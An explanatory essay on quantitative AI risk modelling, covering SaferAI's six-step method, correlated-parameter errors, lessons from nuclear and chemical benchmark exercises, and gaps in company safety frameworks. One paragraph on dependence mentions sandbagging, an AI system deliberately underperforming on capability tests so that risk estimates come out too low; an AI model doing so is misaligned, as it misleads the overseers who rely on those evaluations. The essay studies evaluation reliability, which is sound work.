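# Testing AI risk frameworks with expert elicitation and external panels, and the limits of one organisation's judgement

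## What is a structured AI risk framework, and which parts of it are judgement?

An AI risk framework is an organised scheme for identifying, modelling and judging the harms that an AI system might cause or make worse. Most frameworks that AI companies have published use thresholds. The company tests its system for a dangerous capability, such as finding security holes in software, and a high enough score triggers extra safeguards. But the score measures only a source of risk. The amount of harm also depends on who uses the system, what they attack, how often they try and how well the target defends itself. A risk model covers these factors by setting out explicitly how a hazard leads to harm, with steps or causes that can be given probabilities.

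The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now calls for this kind of modelling from providers of the most advanced models, using "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, that the Code does not define these methods and that the field has no consensus on them. The catastrophes that the risk models describe have not happened, so nobody can settle the question by checking past cases. Most of what goes into a risk model therefore has to come from people's judgement, and often those people all work for one organisation.

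### The six steps

One of the most fully worked examples comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a six-step method. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The six steps are as follows.

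1. Choose the scenarios. Each one fixes an actor, a target and a method of attack, for instance a competent criminal group that breaks into a small company, copies its files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.
2. Break each scenario into parameters, meaning the numbers that the model needs. For the ransomware case these are how many groups try, how often each group tries in a year, how likely each step of the attack is to work, and how much damage a success does. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour.
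3. Set a baseline, the value of each parameter when attackers make little or no use of AI. The modellers take this from incident reports, historical frequencies and case studies, and a domain expert reviews it.
4. Choose indicators. Nobody can directly observe how much a new AI system would help a criminal group, so the method relies on stand-ins, mainly benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One of them is Cybench, a set of hacking exercises of graded difficulty.
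5. Estimate the uplift, which is the increase in risk, or in the attacker's success, that access to AI causes. Experts look at a benchmark task and suppose that it is the hardest one the AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate what each parameter would be if the attackers had that system. The method aims for about five levels of difficulty per parameter, and experts answer through the IDEA protocol, a structured panel procedure.
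6. Combine the results. The modellers fit a probability distribution to each estimate and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for every parameter over and over and computes the risk each time. The output is a range of annual damage.

Behind all six sits a short equation:

Risk = frequency of attempts × probability that the whole sequence succeeds × harm from a success

For deliberate misuse, the first term splits again into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes. In an invented example, fifty groups each try four times a year, for a total of 200 attempts. If one attempt in sixteen succeeds and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected damage is $12.5 million a year.

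SaferAI's modellers do not yet recommend using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish them anyway because a specific number lets critics say where they disagree, which a phrase like "significant uplift" does not. That seems right, but it works best for disagreements about numbers. A critic who thinks the model has the wrong parts cannot express that objection by changing a number.

### Trees and networks

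To estimate the middle term of the equation, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, we need a diagram of how the steps fit together. Three kinds are common in this field. Engineers developed the first two for industries such as nuclear power, and the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both.

A fault tree works backwards from a bad outcome to its causes. The modeller writes the outcome, such as "the company's files are encrypted", at the top and asks what combinations of lower-level events could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

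An event tree starts with a single event and branches at each point where something may or may not work. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the example of a developer releasing a model that can write highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree first branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks. If someone does, it branches on whether existing defences detect the new method, and if they don't, on whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. Each path ends in a different outcome, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives its likelihood.

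A Bayesian network is more general. Its variables are joined by arrows, with no loops, and each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the variables that point to it. The network can represent one cause that affects several steps at once, and new evidence about one variable can be used to update the probabilities of the others. However, each added yes-or-no cause doubles the size of a variable's table, so a variable with three such causes needs eight rows and one with ten needs 1,024. Because loops are not allowed, a standard network also cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. SaferAI combines its estimates in a Bayesian network that contains fragments of fault and event trees.

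### Scope, structure and parameters

Three different layers of judgement go into a model of this kind. Scope is the choice of which scenarios to model at all. Structure is the choice of variables and links inside a scenario, and of how they combine. Parameters are the numbers that go into that structure. The nuclear industry draws nearly the same lines. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, a manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divide what analysts do not know into completeness, model and parameter uncertainty, and prescribe a separate treatment for each. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment.)

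The first of SaferAI's steps sets the scope. The method's example taxonomies allow 560 combinations of actor, target and attack, and the cyber paper models nine scenarios. Some selection is unavoidable, but anything left out adds nothing to the estimated total risk. For this reason, participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues suspected that many current models are in effect lower bounds on risk. A lower bound is still useful for comparing defences, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

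Structural choices are made mostly at steps two and six, but also at step four, because tying a parameter to one benchmark rather than another assumes something about what affects that parameter. Small structural choices can change the result even if every input number stays the same. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each route works half the time. If the attacker can try both independently, an OR gate gives a 0.75 chance of getting in. If trying one route rules out the other, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the chance is 0.5. SaferAI's method has a separate gate for each case, and someone has to judge which one fits.

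Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between structure and parameters is not perfectly sharp. One example is the "leak" term that modellers often add to a gate, a small probability that the outcome comes about by a route not in the diagram. SaferAI sets this term to zero in its gates for simplicity, though it says it does not claim to have included every route. The zero is formally a parameter, but in effect it is a claim about structure, because it removes every attack path that the modellers did not think of.

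Parameters are the most visible layer, and the one that formal procedures are applied to. In the cyber work, SaferAI consulted experts informally on the choice of scenarios and asked them to review the baselines, but the multi-round panel procedure covered only step five, after the structure was in place. Jackson and colleagues stress that modellers make structural choices before they estimate any parameter, and find those choices hard to revisit afterwards.

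### Four steps, each with an even chance

A small example shows how much can go wrong in the structure while every parameter is correct. Take an attack with four steps, all of which must succeed. Experts study the matter and conclude that each step succeeds half the time. They are right. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or one in sixteen.

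Suppose that attackers come in two kinds, in equal numbers. Skilled attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.9, and unskilled ones with probability 0.1. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, so the experts' estimates do not change. But a skilled attacker completes all four steps with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.656, and an unskilled one with probability 0.1⁴, which is 0.0001. The average is 0.328, which raises expected damage in the invented ransomware case above from $12.5 million to about $66 million a year.

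The gap depends on how much the attackers differ.

| Success per step (skilled / unskilled) | Average per step | Chance that all four steps succeed | Expected annual damage in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 | $12.5 million |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.078 | $15.5 million |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.124 | $24.8 million |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.206 | $41.1 million |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.328 | $65.6 million |

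Modest differences have only a modest effect on the estimate over four steps, but the error grows with longer chains. SaferAI asked the reviewer of one of its baseline models to check twelve probabilities. Over twelve steps, the most extreme mix in the table makes success nearly 600 times as likely as the independent calculation gives.

The error can also run in the other direction. If two of these steps sit under an OR gate, so that either is enough, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.75. The true figure for the mixed population of attackers is 0.59, because the unskilled tend to fail at both. When steps share a cause, assuming independence understates the chance that all of them succeed and overstates the chance that at least one does, so a modeller cannot fix the problem by adding a general safety margin to the estimate.

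SaferAI took some account of this problem. Each of its scenarios fixes a tier of attacker, which should narrow the spread in skill a good deal. Murray and colleagues also name the standard remedy, a common parent, which is one variable for attacker skill with an arrow to every step it affects. It is less clear whether the cyber models use it. In one passage, they write that the cyber example leaves out "these more advanced methods" for simplicity, which may refer only to the statistical alternatives. In another, they write that common parents take care of shared causes such as skill.

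A second solution is to change the wording of the question. If an expert estimates each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps have succeeded, multiplication gives the right answer. Nine out of ten attackers who get past the first step are skilled, so the second step succeeds 82 per cent of the time among them, the third 89 per cent and the fourth 90 per cent. The product of 0.5, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90 is 0.33. Murray and colleagues describe their probabilities as conditional in this way, but when they prompt language models to act as experts, they ask for the mean success rate across attempts that vary with "actor skill and target defenses". Someone who averages over all attempts will answer 0.5 four times. (The prompt leaves room for assumptions about the particular step, which could restore the condition.) Even with perfect wording, the expert has to remember that the attackers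 who reach step four are more skilled on average than those who started, which is hard to do while filling in dozens of cells.

The same arithmetic applies when all attackers are alike and only the experts are unsure. A modeller who thinks it equally likely that every step has probability 0.9 or that every step has probability 0.1 should also expect success 0.33 of the time. Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and Drouin and colleagues tell them to account for it when several estimates are based on the same data. SaferAI's simulation captures part of it by taking all the values in each run from a single expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about one step stays pessimistic about the next. This keeps each expert's opinions consistent but doesn't account for differences between attackers.

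Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and they call this assumption "rarely justified". An AI system that helps with writing malware will probably also help with evading detection, so AI is a shared cause of success at both. They explain that modellers keep assuming independence because each pair of parameters that might be correlated adds a question for experts who are already short of time. Five parameters have ten such pairs, and ten parameters have forty-five.

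### Working without outcomes

An insurer who models floods can detect a bad assumption of this kind by comparing the model with flood records, even without knowing where the assumption is, but AI risk modellers mostly cannot do this. Cybersecurity panels have it easier because they can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, although those records seldom show whether AI played a part. Panels on biological weapons have far less evidence, and as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, they must reason about attacks that have not occurred. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can show that a model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, and that the purpose of the model is to avoid those outcomes.

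Structured expert elicitation and external panels can partly substitute for outcome data. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, recording and combining expert judgements. It provides parameter values when there are no frequencies to count, and a written record of each expert's judgement and reasons. An external panel is a group of reviewers who did not build the framework and do not answer to those who did. Without outcome data, bad results will not reveal that a modeller left out a scenario or a common cause, so someone with no stake in the model has to check for omissions.

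Validation means gathering evidence that a model is fit for its stated use, and agreement among experts is only one kind of evidence. In the four-step example, a panel could agree on 0.5 for every step, and be correct, and the model would still understate the risk fivefold. Murray and colleagues concede that, in their own checks, two independent methods may agree and both be wrong. They hope to register predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks, and then compare those predictions with the results.

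## Do separate teams given the same problem build the same risk model?

Researchers can test how much a risk model depends on the people who built it, even when the harm has never happened. They give several teams the same problem and information, keep them from consulting each other, and compare the results. Nuclear and chemical safety specialists have done this since the 1980s. The teams' results often differed by a factor of ten or more, and occasionally by a factor of more than 10,000.

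### Thirteen groups and the Chernobyl caesium

One of these tests is especially useful because the models' results could also be compared with real outcomes. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, radioactive caesium-137 fell on the farmland around Prague, and Czech scientists measured it in soil, food and people for the next three years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turned the measurements into a blind test. Hoffman, who chaired the working group, and Thiessen published an account of it in 1996. The official record is the IAEA's *Validation of models using Chernobyl fallout data from the Central Bohemia region* (1995).

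Thirteen participants from twelve countries sent in fourteen sets of predictions, because one of them ran two models. All received the same data, which covered caesium levels in the air, rainfall, soil samples from 152 sites, and local farming and diets. The organisers did not name the region until the predictions were in. Participants had to predict how much caesium would turn up in milk, meat, crops and the human body in each quarter.

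The teams mostly agreed on how much caesium had landed on the ground, which they could read almost directly from the soil samples. They agreed much less about how much ended up in beef and pork. For beef, the highest prediction was about a thousand times the lowest at some points in 1986 and 1987, although most predictions were within a factor of ten of the measured average. For pork, the spread grew from about a factor of ten in 1986 to about a hundred in 1989. Despite these differences, most estimates of the total radiation dose over three years were within a factor of three of each other, because errors in timing largely cancel out in a cumulative total.

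Many of the errors came from assumptions about farms. Beef cattle in Central Bohemia live in barns and eat stored feed for most of the year, but some modellers with North American experience assumed they grazed all year. One group assumed that a dairy cow swallows two kilograms of soil a day. Another group used a model designed for routine discharges from nuclear plants, which calculated the caesium in milk from whatever the cow was eating at the time. It left out the caesium already stored in the cow's muscle, so it predicted clean milk too soon after the cows moved from contaminated winter feed to fresh grass, and adjusting the soil or feed data would not have fixed this error.

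The Hungarian entry, a model called TERNIRBU, shows how errors can cancel out. Burgman, Layman and French (2021) explain in *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* that it overestimated the caesium in people in 1987 because it overestimated the caesium in their diet. For early 1989 it underestimated the typical level, because the modeller had assumed that farmers ploughed both pastures and cropland deeply, which would have left less caesium for plants to take up. Even so, its 1989 prediction for the most contaminated people was about right, because it also exaggerated how much people differ from one another.

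The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. The measured levels in early 1989 had a geometric mean of 2.7 becquerels per kilogram of body weight and a geometric standard deviation of 1.9, which means that a person two standard deviations above the typical level carried

2.7 × 1.9 × 1.9 ≈ 9.7.

Now take an invented model that halves the typical level to 1.35 and raises the spread to 2.7. It gives

1.35 × 2.7 × 2.7 ≈ 9.8.

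The model's results are almost perfect at the upper end even though both inputs are badly wrong, so anyone who checked it only against the highest readings would have passed it.

Good overall results did not guarantee a sound model either. The Romanian entry, LINDOZ, was consistently the most accurate, and its 1989 prediction of how caesium levels varied between people was nearly perfect. But when its builders saw the data, they found numerous errors that had offset each other and made the first results better than the model justified, so they changed its structure.

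The participants were not much better at judging their own uncertainty. Only seven of the fourteen entries included confidence intervals by the deadline, and most of these were based on the modeller's own judgement of how reliable the result was. Only three groups tried to predict how caesium levels would vary between people, which the IAEA considered the hardest question in the test.

Thiessen, Napier and colleagues (2005) later located the disagreement more precisely by comparing predictions for a 1963 release of radioactive iodine from Hanford, an American plutonium works. Estimates of how much iodine had landed at a given place differed between participants by a factor of 5 to 80. After the researchers adjusted for those differences, the predicted doses to children from food and drink still varied about tenfold, so a good deal of disagreement came from later stages of the modelling.

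### Reactors and an ammonia plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a series of similar exercises on nuclear safety analysis. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, lists four, on system reliability, common cause failures, human reliability and accident sequences. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, counts fifteen teams from eleven countries in the human reliability exercise.

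In the exercise on system reliability, each team gave an error range around its result, and these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of best estimates between the teams. Someone with only one team's report would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty. The ranges that SaferAI gets from its Monte Carlo simulation could have the same problem, because the simulation varies the numbers but not the structure of the model.

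The most detailed comparison is the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe it in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. Seven teams, including consultants, research institutes, a university department and Britain's safety regulator, analysed the same ammonia storage plant. They visited the site together, and the organisers shared the answers to each team's questions with all of them. Each team first looked for hazards using its own methods. The scenarios they selected differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important ones.

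The teams then estimated how often each of eleven agreed accidents would happen. Six teams gave numerical frequencies, which differed by up to four orders of magnitude, partly because the teams had made different basic assumptions. For one pipe, one team had considered a ten-metre section and others 800 or 900 metres. Some teams allowed for the hours in a year when a pipe was in use, and others assumed it was always in use. The organisers therefore fixed these assumptions (ten metres of pipe, for instance, and ten truck deliveries a year) and had the teams recalculate. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, before and after the recalculation, for seven of the accidents.

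| Accident | Each team's own assumptions | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch distribution pipe ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| Twenty-inch pipe ruptures | 100 | 15 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Across all eleven accidents, the median ratio fell from about 150 to about 44. The shared assumptions removed nearly all the disagreement about some pipes but did little or nothing to reduce it for most of the other equipment. The increase for the truck's tank comes from one team, whose estimate rose about 600-fold. That rise may well be a mistake, since applying the team's original failure rate to the agreed fifteen hours a year gives a figure close to its original estimate.

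The truck's unloading arm is the more interesting exception. Five teams estimated that it would break or disconnect between once in 170,000 years and once in nearly seven million, while the sixth estimated about once in 500 years. The sixth team had split the event into four causes: the arm itself breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic and note that without it the spread would look like most of the others. But a truck could plausibly drive off while still connected. We can't tell from the comparison whether the sixth team guessed too high or the other five gave too little weight to causes without published data.

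Lauridsen and colleagues wanted to separate how much of the remaining disagreement came from data and how much from modelling. They couldn't, because the teams had broken the plant down into such different sets of events that nobody could feed the same inputs into all the models. The apparent differences in data were also partly differences in judgement, because some teams picked different numbers from the same source. The organisers used the term "operational" uncertainty for everything that comes from analysts' choices and working constraints, and concluded that most of the causes they had found were of this kind.

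The teams also disagreed widely about consequences. Several analysed a "catastrophic rupture" of the big refrigerated tank, but some took this to mean that the entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank failed and the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed that 40 per cent of the roof gave way. For a ship's tank spilling ammonia onto water, the teams' estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. In calm weather, the distance at which the gas would kill one person in a hundred was 65 metres in one analysis and 10 kilometres in two others. The science here was unsettled, and a better definition of the scenario would not have helped much.

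The teams agreed more closely on how to rank the accidents. All six that calculated frequencies put the rupture of a truck's tank at or near the bottom of the list, and four of them put a failure of the ship's unloading arm at the top. This supports the common defence that risk models are more reliable for comparing risks than for measuring them. However, the seventh team nearly reversed the order. It counted how many independent faults each accident required, without considering how likely each fault was. The tank rupture required only one or two faults and the arm failure required four, so the team ranked the rupture among the most likely accidents and the arm failure among the least likely. The teams therefore agreed on the ranking only when they had made the same basic choice about how to structure the model.

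These differences were large enough to affect decisions. Planners in some countries draw a line around a plant where the annual risk of death, for someone who never leaves that spot, is one in 100,000. Among the five teams with comparable results, the average radius of this line ranged from 125 metres to 1,310 metres, so the restricted area would range from about 0.05 to 5.4 square kilometres. All the teams that calculated the risk of accidents with many deaths agreed that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit. But this was an easy case, because the organisers had invented an unrealistically dense population next to the plant to make the differences between the analyses visible.

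### How analysts choose a structure

Burgman and colleagues attribute results like these to the expert mode, a term they take from Franco and Montibeller. In this mode, analysts work mostly on their own, occasionally consulting a colleague or stakeholder, and apply model structures and assumptions they already know. Universities seldom teach people how to build a quantitative model, so analysts learn from early mentors and from practice. If cattle grazed outdoors in winter in every model they have built before, they may never think to ask whether that is true in a new problem.

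Formal elicitation usually covers only a model's parameters, as it did at SaferAI. But Burgman and colleagues see no reason why anchoring, overconfidence and the other biases that affect estimates should not also affect model-building. Methods for building models in groups exist, but few analysts use them.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, British modellers advised that shielding vulnerable people would reduce deaths, but their models left out agency staff who worked in several care homes and could carry the virus between them. Ian Hall, one of the modellers, later said that plenty of academics and policymakers could probably have told them about this if anyone had asked.

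Habit can also help. The Romanian modeller in the Chernobyl test assumed that people in the unnamed region ate roughly what people around Bucharest ate, and he was close enough. The IAEA found that the best predictions came from people who knew the region or a similar one, had taken part in earlier tests and had a suitable model. It acknowledged that some had succeeded because their first-hand knowledge happened to be right. Relying on habit produced some of the best predictions and some of the worst, and before the organisers named the region, modellers could not be sure which kind theirs were.

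The groups in the test did not have equivalent training, which complicates one conclusion that Burgman and colleagues draw from it, that equivalent training and shared data are not enough to guarantee consistent predictions. Only some of the groups knew Central European farming, many worked as volunteers with little time to spare, and one of the Czech participants had helped to organise the test data. More closely matched groups might have agreed more. ASSURANCE is better evidence for the claim, since its teams were all established risk analysts, but they had limited contact with the plant's staff, and the organisers admitted that they had worded some of the shared scenarios ambiguously. The results of a well-funded team with full access to a site would probably be easier to reproduce than these figures suggest.

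AI risk modellers can write their scenarios more carefully than the ASSURANCE organisers did. But attackers, unlike caesium, change their behaviour in response to countermeasures, and AI risk modellers lack the decades of records that chemical engineers have on broken pipes. Independent teams are therefore unlikely to agree more closely about AI-assisted cyberattacks than about ammonia.

### When teams agree

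If several teams reach very different answers, at most one of them can be right, and a decision-maker who had commissioned only one analysis would have had no warning that it might be wrong. But the spread of answers does not show which teams are mistaken. Measurements showed this in Central Bohemia, but at the ammonia plant there was nothing to measure. American nuclear regulators faced the same problem when two studies of earthquake hazard contradicted each other.

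Most models can also be wrong in the same direction. Almost every model in the Chernobyl test overestimated the caesium in people in 1986 and 1987, so an average of the predictions would have been too high. An earlier test using Chernobyl data from thirteen sites had found the same tendency. Hoffman reports in *The Use of Chernobyl Fallout Data to Test Model Predictions* that models commonly used for American regulation often overpredicted by a factor of around ten or more, usually because their builders had made cautious assumptions at several stages and the resulting overestimates multiplied. Four stages that each overestimate by a factor of 1.8 make the final result about ten times too high. Analysts trained in the same regulatory tradition would tend to make the same error, so their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

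In the ASSURANCE figures, two teams gave the same frequency for a failure of the ship's unloading arm, 0.00048 a year, because both had multiplied eight deliveries a year by the same failure rate of 0.00006 per delivery. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the failure rate is right. If two AI risk teams both took their attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK and their capability indicators from Cybench, agreement between their results would be similarly weak evidence that those shared inputs are right.

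A second team is still worth having, because comparison exposes mistakes that internal checks miss. Every entry in the Chernobyl test was supposed to have passed quality control, but participants later found typing errors in their code and changes they had made in one part of a program and forgotten to make in another. The IAEA concluded that more than one group should independently address the critical questions in an assessment, and that the groups should then work out why their answers differ. In ASSURANCE, this last step uncovered the ten-metre pipe and the three meanings of "catastrophic rupture".

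## Which assumptions in AI risk frameworks come from the organisation that built them?

Modellers often publish the choices behind an AI risk model along with their reasons, so a reader can find those choices without comparing the model with another team's. A different team would probably make the same choice if it followed from evidence, but might not if it was made for convenience or to suit a particular purpose.

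### Which scenarios count

SaferAI gets its 560 combinations by crossing three published lists. A scale from RAND, an American research institute, sorts attackers into five tiers, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The targets come from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure, and the types of attack come from an analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) of more than 12,000 incidents. Modelling one combination can take SaferAI's experts up to a month of part-time work. At that pace, a single panel would need more than 45 years to cover all 560.

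Murray and colleagues cut the list in two stages. They first dropped implausible combinations, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured scenarios common in the historical record. They then looked for cases where they expected AI to matter most, because it makes attackers more skilled, lets them attack more often or opens up new kinds of attack. The nine scenarios in the cyber paper are 1.6 per cent of the combinations, though they presumably cover a much larger share of real attacks.

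Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours the familiar. Experts had told them that AI might produce entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks autonomous vehicles with an AI worm. They defend the omission by saying that they are looking only twelve months ahead, when such attacks will probably be a small part of the total. Another organisation could reasonably make a different forecast.

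Meta made nearly the opposite choice. One of its cyber thresholds describes an AI system that takes over a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that focusing on rare, spectacular attacks can distract from the ordinary ones that AI is gradually making easier. (Jackson also led the workshop report cited in earlier sections.) The paper describes how quickly ordinary attacks changed in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. SaferAI's lists cover both kinds of attacker, but records from before 2025 would have been a poor guide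 to their methods.

Companies also differ on which attackers their thresholds cover. Amazon's critical threshold covers a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Microsoft's covers both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts. An AI system that helped only experts could therefore cross Microsoft's threshold without crossing Amazon's.

### What counts as harm, and compared with what

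SaferAI measures the harm from cyberattacks in US dollars. This works well for ransomware, because ransoms, repairs and lost business all have a dollar cost, but less well for espionage against government agencies, which is also a cyber risk. For a pandemic, someone would have to decide how many dollars a death is worth, or report deaths separately and give up the single total.

Some published thresholds come close to setting such a price. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote xAI's definition of a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If the casualties and the damage in each definition are equally bad, xAI's implies about $10 million per death and OpenAI's roughly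 $100 million per casualty, about ten times as much. The companies probably did not mean these as prices, but anyone adding deaths and damage together would need such a figure.

SaferAI's simulation also works with average damage, which can hide the worst cases. In the invented ransomware example from earlier, 12.5 attacks succeed each year and each costs $1 million. Suppose one success in a thousand costs $10 billion instead. Expected damage rises from $12.5 million to about $137 million a year, but actual damage is still around $12.5 million in about 79 years out of 80 and exceeds $10 billion in the other. Murray and colleagues explain that their ranges capture experts' uncertainty about the average and leave out this kind of variation, which is a large omission for anyone worried mainly about catastrophes. They expect to understate the risk when a few events cause most of the harm, and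 recommend modelling those events separately.

The organisation also chooses the baseline against which it measures added risk. SaferAI's baseline assumes little or no use of AI, while many developers compare a new system with the AI systems already available. If ten successive systems each raise the risk by 10 per cent, each increase looks small, but together they raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing against existing AI can gradually normalise intolerable risks. SaferAI's baseline avoids this problem but is becoming harder to measure. Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues expected data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers adopted it.

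### Dependence and detail

The four-step example showed that treating parameters as independent can cause large errors. SaferAI partly adopts this assumption by policy. To keep its models simple, it avoids steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path. It also leaves out the link between how likely attacks are to succeed and how many people attempt them, although Murray and colleagues expect better odds to attract more attackers.

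Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little or a lot. If it helps a little, 40 groups each make one attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success. If it helps a lot, 120 groups each make one attempt with a 15 per cent chance. The correct expected number of successful attacks is ten, the average of two and eighteen. A modeller who averages the number of groups and the chance of success separately gets 80 groups with a 10 per cent chance, which gives only eight.

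A more serious dependence affects all the scenarios. If the testers fail to draw out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging), the risk estimate for every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues predict that this common cause would outweigh every other parameter if it were included in the model, but they leave it for future work.

Limited expert time leads to other assumptions. In the cyber models, SaferAI does not estimate how much AI helps with steps that attackers already complete more than 85 per cent of the time. Ignoring one such step makes little difference, since its success rate can rise by at most 18 per cent, but ignoring three could miss an increase of up to 63 per cent in the chance of a successful attack.

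Expert review may not catch choices of this kind. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This shows that he was paying attention to the numbers, but they did not test whether he would notice a missing step or link, which might have been harder.

### Three ways to model the same risk

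Jackson and colleagues' threshold paper begins with the decision a risk model is supposed to inform. They want to estimate the probability that AI has pushed some type of cyber threat past the point where a company or government should act. Their proposed Bayesian network would contain variables for what the AI system can do, how attackers behave and how strong the defences are. An arrow might run from the system's autonomy to the attacker's ability to attack many targets at once. The final variable would have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Analysts could suppose that the risk has become intolerable and work backwards through the network to find the most likely causes.

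Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) start a stage earlier in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, with a systematic search for hazards. According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, assessors go through four categories of "aspects": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (roughly, the access and tools that let it act) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, they ask what could go wrong if the system is competent and if it isn't. They then trace paths to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

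| Proposal | Starting point | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's scenario models | An attacker, a target and a type of attack | Range of average annual damage, in dollars | Attacks outside the chosen scenarios |
| Bayesian network for thresholds | A line that the risk should not cross | Probability that the risk has crossed it | The order of steps in a particular attack |
| Aspect-based hazard search | The features of the AI system | Risk level on a banded scale | Differences in risk within a band |

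The starting point affects what each method can find. Every combination on SaferAI's cyber list includes an attacker, so the list could not produce an accident that an incompetent AI system causes by itself. The aspect-based search could produce one, but Murray and colleagues consider the number of scenarios it generates potentially overwhelming. SaferAI's narrower models give more detail on which step of an attack a defender should try to block. The threshold network can combine several routes to the same harm, and the defences that affect them, in one calculation.

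The two cyber proposals use more similar techniques than their descriptions suggest. Jackson and colleagues present Bayesian networks as an alternative to fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation, partly because simulation typically needs historical data. SaferAI uses all three together and runs its simulation on expert estimates. Jackson and colleagues also list coping with scarce data as a strength of their method, but concede that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex network.

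Their results are still hard to compare. For example, SaferAI might estimate the average damage from one ransomware scenario at $50 million to $400 million a year, while the threshold network might give a 20 per cent probability that the risk from AI-assisted phishing is intolerable. To find out whether these results agreed, someone would have to define "intolerable" in dollars, estimate how much ransomware begins with phishing, and scale up SaferAI's result from one type of attacker and target to all of them. These are all new judgements, and the comparison could easily depend more on them than on the original models. The aspect-based method adds a further difficulty, because its bands are so wide that a risk might double and stay in the same band.

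The workshop report compares the two cyber proposals and calls the aspect-based method "robust and defensible". Its authors include people who built each of the three, so the report is well informed but not independent.

### The developers' own frameworks

SaferAI has also assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria, and no company scored above 10 per cent for having a way to discover risks outside the categories it already tracks. Most companies track two to four categories, and most don't explain what they left out. OpenAI and Meta do publish criteria for including a risk, but one is that the risk must be measurable, which could exclude a serious risk that nobody knows how to measure.

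One criterion asks whether third parties validate the company's risk models.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, Meta, OpenAI |
| 10% | Microsoft |
| 0% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Nvidia |

A score of 50 per cent means a framework addresses the criterion moderately, with important gaps, and zero means it doesn't mention the criterion. Even Anthropic's commitment was narrow, because it expected auditors of its security arrangements to validate the threat modelling behind them but made no similar statement about the threat models for its main risk categories. These scores apply to the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

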